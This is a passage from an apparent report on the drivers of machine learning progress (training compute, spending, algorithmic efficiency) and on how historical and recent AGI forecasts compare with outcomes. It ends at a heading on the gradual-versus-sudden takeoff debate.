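About 98% of the final level comes in the last ten years, although the growth rate never changes. Someone looking back after 30 years would also have found that 98% of the growth had come in the previous decade. So the impression that nearly everything happened recently is not evidence of an acceleration.

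This explanation works better for counts of users, papers or revenue than for capabilities. On Epoch AI's scale, capabilities rise by roughly the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by ten, so if compute grew by a constant factor each year, capabilities would rise in a straight line.

To show a real acceleration, we need a growth rate that rose. The best long record is for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for more than 100 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, which is close to the 50% a year in the example. After 2010 it doubled about every six months. Epoch AI puts the later rate at 4.4 times a year. Ten years of growth at 50% a year multiply compute by 58, while ten years at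 4.4 times a year multiply it by 2.7 million.

Estimates of the compute used by individual systems are rough. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, while the ratio is about 480 in Epoch AI's list. The trend before 2010 also rests on just 19 systems. But the plausible range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months afterwards, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole change. Sevilla and colleagues found that growth became steeper around 2010 without a sudden jump, and starting the new period in 2012 hardly changes the result.

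Other measures sped up later. Méndez Isla and colleagues found that the number of papers using machine learning terms grew steadily from 1990 to about 2015 and then much faster. Epoch AI dates another acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found the same break with a similar method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. However, in simulated histories with no acceleration, their test wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that each leading company had sped up only once. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale reasoning training later.

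So the growth rate did rise, at least for training compute. But the last decade would have looked dramatic even if the percentage growth rate had stayed constant.

### Computing power and money

Before 2010, training compute kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because researchers mostly got more compute by buying newer computers. Since then, according to Epoch AI, most of the growth has come from higher spending. Training compute has grown 4.4 times a year. If better hardware still multiplied it by 1.5 each year, buying more chips and running them for longer would account for the remaining factor of about 2.9.

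Moore's law alone is also too slow to explain the return of neural networks. Growth of 50% a year from 1990 to 2008 gives a factor of about 1,500, far short of the million that Dean thinks neural networks needed. Dean also reports that in 2008 researchers used graphics chips to make some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster. Multiplying the two gives about 107,000, so researchers would still have needed roughly nine times more from extra processors or longer training.

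Spending on the largest scale came later. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate group of very large models, trained by large corporations, that started with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. They chose the group partly by eye and acknowledge that other readings of the data are possible. By 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

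Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it was. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. That is still much faster than the 50% a year of the decades before 2010, but it will be expensive to sustain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings.

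### How to measure better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that gets the same score with a sixth of the compute is six times as efficient. Efficiency is hard to measure because companies usually introduce better methods and more compute together, and either could explain a better score.

Ho and colleagues started from a capability score, *C*, built in the same way as Epoch AI's index. They assumed that it depends on training compute, *F*, as follows:

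*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Within a family *b* stays the same, so plotting capability against the logarithm of compute gives a line with slope *k*. The average slope across the three families was 0.168.

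With *k*, Ho and colleagues could calculate *b* for other models. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays fixed while *b* rises by 0.297, *k* ln *F* must fall by 0.297, so ln *F* falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Since *e*^1.77 is about 6, a company needs about a sixth as much compute as it did the year before to reach the same capability.

Gains in compute and efficiency multiply. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations for one training run, then a year later uses 4.4 × 10^24 operations with methods six times as efficient. The later run has 4.4 × 6, or about 26, times the effective compute of the first. In the formula, the extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 4.4 = 0.25 to the capability score, and the better methods add 0.168 × ln 6 = 0.30. The total of 0.55 matches the yearly rise that Ho and colleagues measured.

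That match does not confirm the sixfold estimate, because *b* includes everything compute leaves unexplained, such as better training data as well as better algorithms. The estimate also depends heavily on *k*. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of about 4 times a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to 50 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It cites an older estimate of algorithmic progress of 3 times a year for 2012 to 2023. The newer measure can exaggerate progress if the existing model used compute wastefully.

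Which cause looks more important depends on the estimate of how fast efficiency improves. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, efficiency accounts for 43% of the combined growth if it improves 3-fold each year, 55% if 6-fold and 67% if 20-fold.

### Data, software and people

The effect of more data is difficult to separate from the effect of more compute, because training a transformer takes roughly six operations per weight for every token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10^23. A laboratory that had the same text in 2005 could not have afforded to train such a network on it.

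Data is just as hard to separate from algorithms. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a similar amount of compute to its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests because DeepMind had found a better way to divide a fixed amount of compute between weights and text. Under Ho and colleagues' method, the gain would count as better algorithms, although DeepMind could not have achieved it without more text.

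The order of events helps to distinguish what started the acceleration from what kept it going. By 2009 researchers had ImageNet, huge amounts of web text, and graphics chips that could train neural networks. The largest budgets came years later, as did TensorFlow and PyTorch, the most popular free toolkits. The Torch toolkit dates from 2003, but Krizhevsky wrote his own code to train AlexNet on graphics chips.

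Shared software probably mattered more for how fast the methods spread. Dean thinks its importance "cannot be overstated", because it let researchers test ideas quickly and build on each other's work. He may not be impartial, since he worked at Google, which made TensorFlow, but research did grow quickly, with more than 32 times as many machine learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009. This growth was partly a result of early successes and also a cause of later ones. So was investment, because good results attracted investors, who then paid for larger experiments.

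### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers find it satisfying to build in their knowledge, and doing so usually helps at first, but progress then stalls.

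Language has since become another example. In an interview with Mitchell, Sutton calls the success of language models a total victory over symbolic methods, for which language had been the classic task. Sutton also describes TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play backgammon at world-champion level in the early 1990s. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, later beat the best human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself.

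The cases support a moderate version of this argument. Learned programs replaced hand-written ones as computers improved, but people still built useful knowledge into them, as LeCun did with weight sharing and Pomerleau did with shifted images. In Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit network, modern methods also helped more than extra data.

Sutton doesn't believe that scale has solved learning either. In the interview, he says that today's networks find internal descriptions that fit their training data but aren't good for further learning. When trained on new data, they tend to forget what they had learned.

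In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks, for example, depended on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

Neural networks suit such chips well, as Dean's description of the hardware shows. Their calculations consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding tables of numbers, and they tolerate rounding. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and a finished network can often use 8 or even 4 bits. Less precise numbers need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. A method that needs high precision gains much less. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, so the disadvantage for other methods keeps growing.

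Hooker and Sutton agree that computation matters, and the history fits both arguments. To decide between them, we would need to know how the rejected methods would have performed after decades of investment in hardware made for them, which nobody has tested.

### Can the credit be divided?

Several researchers have found that efficiency gains depend on scale. Epoch AI puts the transformer's efficiency advantage at 10 to 50 times for large training runs, while some other innovations do nothing for small models or make them worse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also describes the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks as widening with model size.

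Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that scaled up between those two points would get the larger gain without any new idea. Multiplying compute by efficiency would attribute that improvement to the algorithm, even though only the extra compute made it available. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, and they say they lacked the data to test this.

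Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has made the strongest recent claim for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If the compute used in the largest runs had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year from GPT-3's total in 2020, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, more than twenty times that figure.

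Kaplan can see training records that outsiders can't, so this statement is better evidence than public estimates of Anthropic's compute. But it covers only most of the year's models, and the most capable ones may have used more compute, as the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. One company's record also can't establish what happened across the industry.

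Models that anyone can download provide some independent support. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models whose underlying networks predicted text equally well. Newer ones still scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as the overall record for downloadable models. Roughly half of the recent progress in downloadable models therefore seems to have come from something other than better text prediction, mainly from training done after the network learned to predict text. That training also uses compute, so the result doesn't show that this half came entirely from better algorithms.

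Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the claim about algorithms, because researchers need compute to find better methods. A company may try hundreds of ideas in small experiments before using a few of them in a large training run, and only that run counts as the model's training compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, therefore model algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. They also note that compute and the length of task AI agents can complete have both grown at constant rates since 2019. If compute and algorithms improve steadily together, we can't tell from the trend in results how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require a period in which one slowed and the other continued.

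Compute was probably the main limit on neural networks before about 2010, since the basic methods already existed and worked on small problems. The evidence that it has been the main limit since then is much weaker. Better algorithms may well have contributed more than larger training runs, as Kaplan says, but companies found many of those algorithms by spending more on experiments.

### Who works on what

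Mitchell emphasises new paradigms as a cause of machine learning's progress, and growth rates don't capture their role. In this account, the field moved from perceptrons to symbolic descriptions, neural networks, probabilistic methods, and finally deep networks. Many of the new approaches came from outside the field or from a new way of framing the problem. Valiant, for example, came from the theory of computation, and reinforcement learning changed what counted as a training signal.

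Mitchell thinks the methods that work best win in the long run. In the short run, personality and persuasion strongly influence who works on which problems. Established researchers are too slow to accept a new paradigm, and Mitchell thinks senior ones are the slowest, probably because they have the most to lose. An idea can also disappear if its inventor doesn't promote it. Rumelhart and Hinton thought they were inventing backpropagation because the people who had found it earlier had failed to convince others that it mattered.

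The reluctance of LeCun's students and of Hinton to enter the ImageNet contest is good evidence for this. That reluctance probably delayed progress by no more than two years, because the first contest was in 2010. If researchers had taken up backpropagation in the 1960s, they might have saved much more time on small problems such as reading digits. But persuading researchers earlier could not have supplied the missing computing power, so it probably would not have brought large image or language networks forward by decades.

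## Forecasts of AGI compared with the record

Marvin Minsky, whose 1969 book with Papert put many researchers off neural networks, made some of the best-known early forecasts of human-level AI. Many forecasts from the last ten years have been too pessimistic, though people often cite early ones like Minsky's as evidence that AI researchers are always too optimistic.

A forecast was too early if its date passed without the event, and too late if the event came well before its date. Otherwise it is still open. In December 2026 the best agents failed most of the professional tax assignments they attempted, so AGI had not arrived under the working definition. Any forecast of AGI before then was too early, unless it used a weaker definition.

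### What the founders expected

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, contains no forecast of human-level AI. McCarthy and his colleagues asked for ten people to work together for two months in 1956. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of a few problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They also wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than a lack of computing power. That was probably a worse mistake than expecting such quick progress, given how much computing power neural networks turned out to need.

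Turing (1950) had made a more exact forecast. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer would imitate a person so well in conversation that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer would therefore fool people at least 30% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans for humans 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) followed Turing's version, in which the interrogator compares a machine with a person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

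Turing's forecast was therefore about 25 years too early. The standard was also rather low, because ELIZA, a simple hand-written program from the 1960s, fooled people 23% of the time in the same test. Turing thought about a billion bits of storage would be enough, and ordinary computers had roughly that much memory by 2000. But a Llama model that also passed has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they need about 6,500 times as much storage as Turing expected.

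In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The music prediction is hard to score because "a competent judge" had already told Simon that one computer's compositions were interesting. Simon also predicted, without giving a date, that machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do "in a visible future".

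Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found many early forecasts, read them in context, and concluded that some, but not all, of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work (Muehlhauser 2016). The statistician I.J. Good gave the most explicit dates. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to start an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he guessed that a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

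Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, and the article has other serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", so the quotation shouldn't count as a forecast.

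Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years is harder to judge. Muehlhauser doubts that it referred to human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's expectation about jobs is therefore consistent with his technical prediction, which was too early.

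| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: fools people 30% of the time | About 2000 | 2024 or 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | Beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest |
| Simon, 1960: any work a person can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| Good, 1962: machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Not yet |
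| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1995 | Not yet |

All six forecasts were too early, but they came from the field's most optimistic members. Claude Shannon, who had co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had a simple, describable job, which fairly describes a trained neural network.

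The earliest known survey, from 1972, also found less optimism than the famous quotations suggest. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The most common answer, more than 50 years, is the only one that could still be right after 2022.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable expert systems. One collection of forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. John McCarthy said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years".

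### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach researchers who would never volunteer a forecast, as well as those who publish them. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered.

The survey asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a harder standard than AGI, because it includes physical work and requires the machine to be cheaper. Respondents were asked to consider when this would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

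*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which had 2,778 respondents. The table gives the results of all three rounds, including answers to a separate question about automating every occupation.

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
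| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Most of the tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the new models seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI much more than their view of any particular task.

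Other surveys from before ChatGPT gave similar dates for the hardest definitions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from 2019, the year before GPT-3 came out, with a 50% date of 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents also answered again, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

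Easier definitions and different samples gave earlier dates. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose median date was 2040. Only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers, and 72 came from a conference on AGI, whose attendees were more likely than most to expect AGI soon.

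### Tasks and occupations

In every survey round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 to 100 years after they could do every task. This makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, because machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

The wording differed in several ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult example may have made full automation seem harder. If someone gives each of two jobs a 50% chance of being automatable by some date, and the two are independent, the chance for both is only 25%. A person who considers jobs one at a time is more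 likely to notice this.

Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question was about occupations, or may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. They don't know which explanation is right. The answers were inconsistent even within one region. In 2016, North American respondents estimated that machines able to do every task were 74 years away, but that machines able to replace AI researchers were 124 years away.

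Smaller changes of wording also changed the forecasts. In 2023, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by certain years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. The combined figure of 2047 is therefore a rough summary of opinions that depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon".

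### How the surveys' milestones turned out

The forecasts of particular tasks are a better test, because some have already come true or failed.

| Task | Survey | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019, about right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by then, too early |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023, slightly late |
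| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2026 at the latest, too late |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, too late |

The last forecast is the most striking failure. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected this task to take 27 years, the longest of the 39 tasks. Its description gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example, and OpenAI's agents solved one of them less than three years later. The respondents already knew about GPT-4, so unfamiliarity with language models doesn't excuse the error.

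A related forecast is harder to score. In 2016, researchers expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 2060, and in 2023 they expected it in about 2045. AI had clearly proved such theorems by late 2026, but the full description of the task also required AI to routinely come up with the theorems itself, and most of its famous results answer questions that mathematicians had already asked.

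### One argument from 2018

Tobias Baumann's 2018 essay *Thoughts on short timelines* put the chance of AGI within ten years at "not more than 1-2%". It defined AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task a person can, which is close to this report's working definition. The forecast runs until late 2028.

Baumann argued that if AGI were ten years away, we would see ground-breaking results all the time. The last result that might qualify was AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and even that seemed unexceptional to Baumann. Progress might accelerate, but technologies such as cars and computer memory had improved smoothly, and AI already attracted so much interest that more money was unlikely to multiply its rate of progress. Baumann also rejected the idea that ignorance justifies giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a decade, because anyone who gave 10% to every dramatic event they knew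 little about would be nearly certain that one of them would happen in that time.

The last argument is still a good one. The first went wrong because Baumann looked for progress in the wrong place. One of the essay's examples of a real breakthrough was a program that trained on a single game and then played many others well. By then Google had published the transformer, and OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT. Skill at many tasks came from predicting text, which few people in 2018 saw as a route to general intelligence. Baumann also underestimated how much more companies would spend.

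A commenter named Matthew replied in 2019 with a probability of at least 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Matthew defined AGI as a system that performs at roughly human level or better in nearly all precisely specified cognitive domains. The reply argued that intelligence is a collection of abilities that grow with computing power and need few special insights. It also named several milestones that Matthew expected within a decade:

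- *News articles that people can't reliably tell from a journalist's.* In OpenAI's own test of GPT-3 in 2020, people identified its short articles correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.
- *High-school mathematics.* DeepSeek's model was getting 71% on a much harder contest by January 2025.
- *A robot hand at least as capable as a small animal's.* Nobody has agreed on a test for this, so it can't be scored.

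Matthew also thought it "a bit likely" that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, which GPT-4.5 did in the five-minute version.

Another commenter, Brian, didn't necessarily disagree with these forecasts, but said they missed the main disagreement. Brian thought the hardest part of AGI might be getting separate abilities to work together, and that a better test would be whether AI could do the whole job of a corporate executive, including meetings and strategic planning. This objection has held up well, since models passed the milestones in language and mathematics years ago but still can't do most professional work unsupervised.

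Seven months later Matthew had changed position and thought AI was "probably at least 30 years away", partly because of Baumann's argument that short timelines would be obvious if true. Matthew had also learned that many AI benchmarks showed steady progress, and gave less weight to impressive demonstrations. These are sensible reasons, but the change came not long before GPT-3, and the evidence since then has favoured the original reply.

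The fact that AGI has not yet arrived is weak evidence about whose forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a deadline and another gave it 2%. If it arrives by then, the first will have assigned ten times as much probability to the outcome as the second. If it doesn't, the second will have assigned 98% and the first 80%, a ratio of only about 1.2. Nearer milestones are therefore more useful evidence.

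### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Leaders of AI labs have given some of the earliest dates for AGI. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. That was too early on any definition that includes ordinary office work. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software a person can, and work by themselves for days or weeks. This forecast is still open, but only just. The best models may already meet the standard in mathematics, but their results on tax work make it doubtful that they do in most fields.

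These leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have to persuade investors to pay for larger ones. Andrej Karpathy, who no longer worked for a large laboratory, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away.

Sceptics have also had trouble forecasting AI progress. In 2017 Brooks wrote that AGI was "far, far further away" than many commentators claimed, but gave no date. Brooks argued that AI was nowhere near doing AI research, since no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student could after a month of classes. That was true at the time, but within about six years GPT-4 could explain and correct such programs.

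The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for Grace's 2023 survey. Even so, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension.

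The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
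| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so these forecasts look too cautious. However, the agents may not have succeeded 80% of the time, so the exact figures remain open.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a different group's median one-year forecasts were mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. It describes the typical survey participant, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional worried about catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The group's median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

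Their accuracy about 2025 is only weak evidence for that date. Predicting next year's score on a known test mostly means extending a trend, but predicting AGI also requires knowing how test scores relate to the ability to do whole jobs.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could attempt almost any task given in words, even if they did many of them badly. They compared these models to the first general-purpose computers, which were slow and unreliable but general. By that definition, forecasts of 2040 or 2060 were decades too late, though they could still prove right if AGI has to do the tasks about as well as a person.

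### What forecasters got wrong

Before about 1973, the best-known forecasters were much too optimistic. Many believed that playing excellent chess required the core of human intelligence, so a program that played well would soon do everything else. Computers did master chess, but with methods that were of little use for seeing or understanding language. In the few decades after about 1973, forecasters more often failed by giving no date, or one too vague to test.

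Since 2016, forecasters have been too optimistic about driving, radiology and folding laundry, and too pessimistic about language and mathematics. After 2018, they most underestimated progress on problems that can be stated completely in writing and have answers a computer can check. Researchers often judged how hard these problems would be for machines by how hard they are for people. Few people can prove an important theorem and almost anyone can fold a shirt, so respondents to the 2016 survey predicted that machines would fold shirts several decades before they proved such theorems. The founders of AI had made a similar mistake about chess, which they considered a test of general intelligence because it is hard for people.

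Forecasters can't correct for past errors just by moving every date earlier or later. AGI would have to do tasks on which they underestimated progress, such as mathematics, but also whole jobs with unclear goals and missing information, and there are hardly any dated forecasts about such jobs to check.

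## Whether a slow history means AGI will come gradually

With so few forecasts about whole jobs to check, people often argue from the pace of machine learning's history instead. The argument goes like this:

- Machine learning took decades to matter.
- AGI would be a further stage of the same technology.
- Technologies of this kind rarely make sudden jumps.
- So AGI will come through many visible steps, each a little more capable than the last.

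In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel contrasts gradual emergence with a "brain in a box" scenario, where little of practical interest happens for years and then one laboratory suddenly has a single system with human-level ability. The difference matters for safety because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a gradual arrival would give people time to test systems slightly below human level and get governments involved. If AGI arrived suddenly, whoever built the first system would have to rely on precautions worked out in advance.

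Machine learning took decades to matter, at least as a research field, largely because computers were weak and data was scarce. Those shortages have eased, and we can learn little about the remaining obstacles from how long the shortages lasted. We also can't work out how much work is left from the field's age, whether we count from 1958, 1980 or 1986.

If AGI grows out of language models, most of the visible steps may already have happened. If it arrives in 2030, a historian could fairly say that it emerged over fifty years, through AlexNet and ChatGPT, but anyone who in 2026 expected several more decades of steps would have been badly wrong. If AGI instead needs a method that nobody has found yet, the progress of language models is a weaker guide to how gradually it will come, and how abruptly new methods tend to arrive matters more.

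### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, we would expect 610 after five years. If a new machine reaches 800 instead, that is 100 years of progress in five, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside it.

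Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the following five.

| Year | Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
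| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet produced a jump of more than ten years.

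This supports the claim that jumps are rare, but AI has many trends. If 50 independent measures of AI each had a 1% chance of a large jump in the next decade, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them jumped. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers that chance. Still, a jump in at least one measure is much more likely than a jump in a particular measure chosen beforehand.

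Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes it hard for a fast-moving field to produce one. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by at least 14 points a year, so a single model would have to add about 140 points, or ten years of progress, to count as even a moderate jump. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 was about 48 points. Progress could therefore be smooth by this measure even if AI went from failing most office work to doing nearly all of it within two years.

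AI progress may already have jumped on another measure, the number of famous mathematics problems settled. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, more were settled in six months of 2026 than in the 34 years to 2025. By AI Impacts' arithmetic, that is at least 33 years ahead of the trend, although it came from a wave of results rather than one advance.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect a large jump near AGI. But it also said such a jump would seem more likely if AI had recently made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already worked to improve. If the six-month wave counts as a jump, it meets that condition, because mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades.

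### Christiano against Yudkowsky

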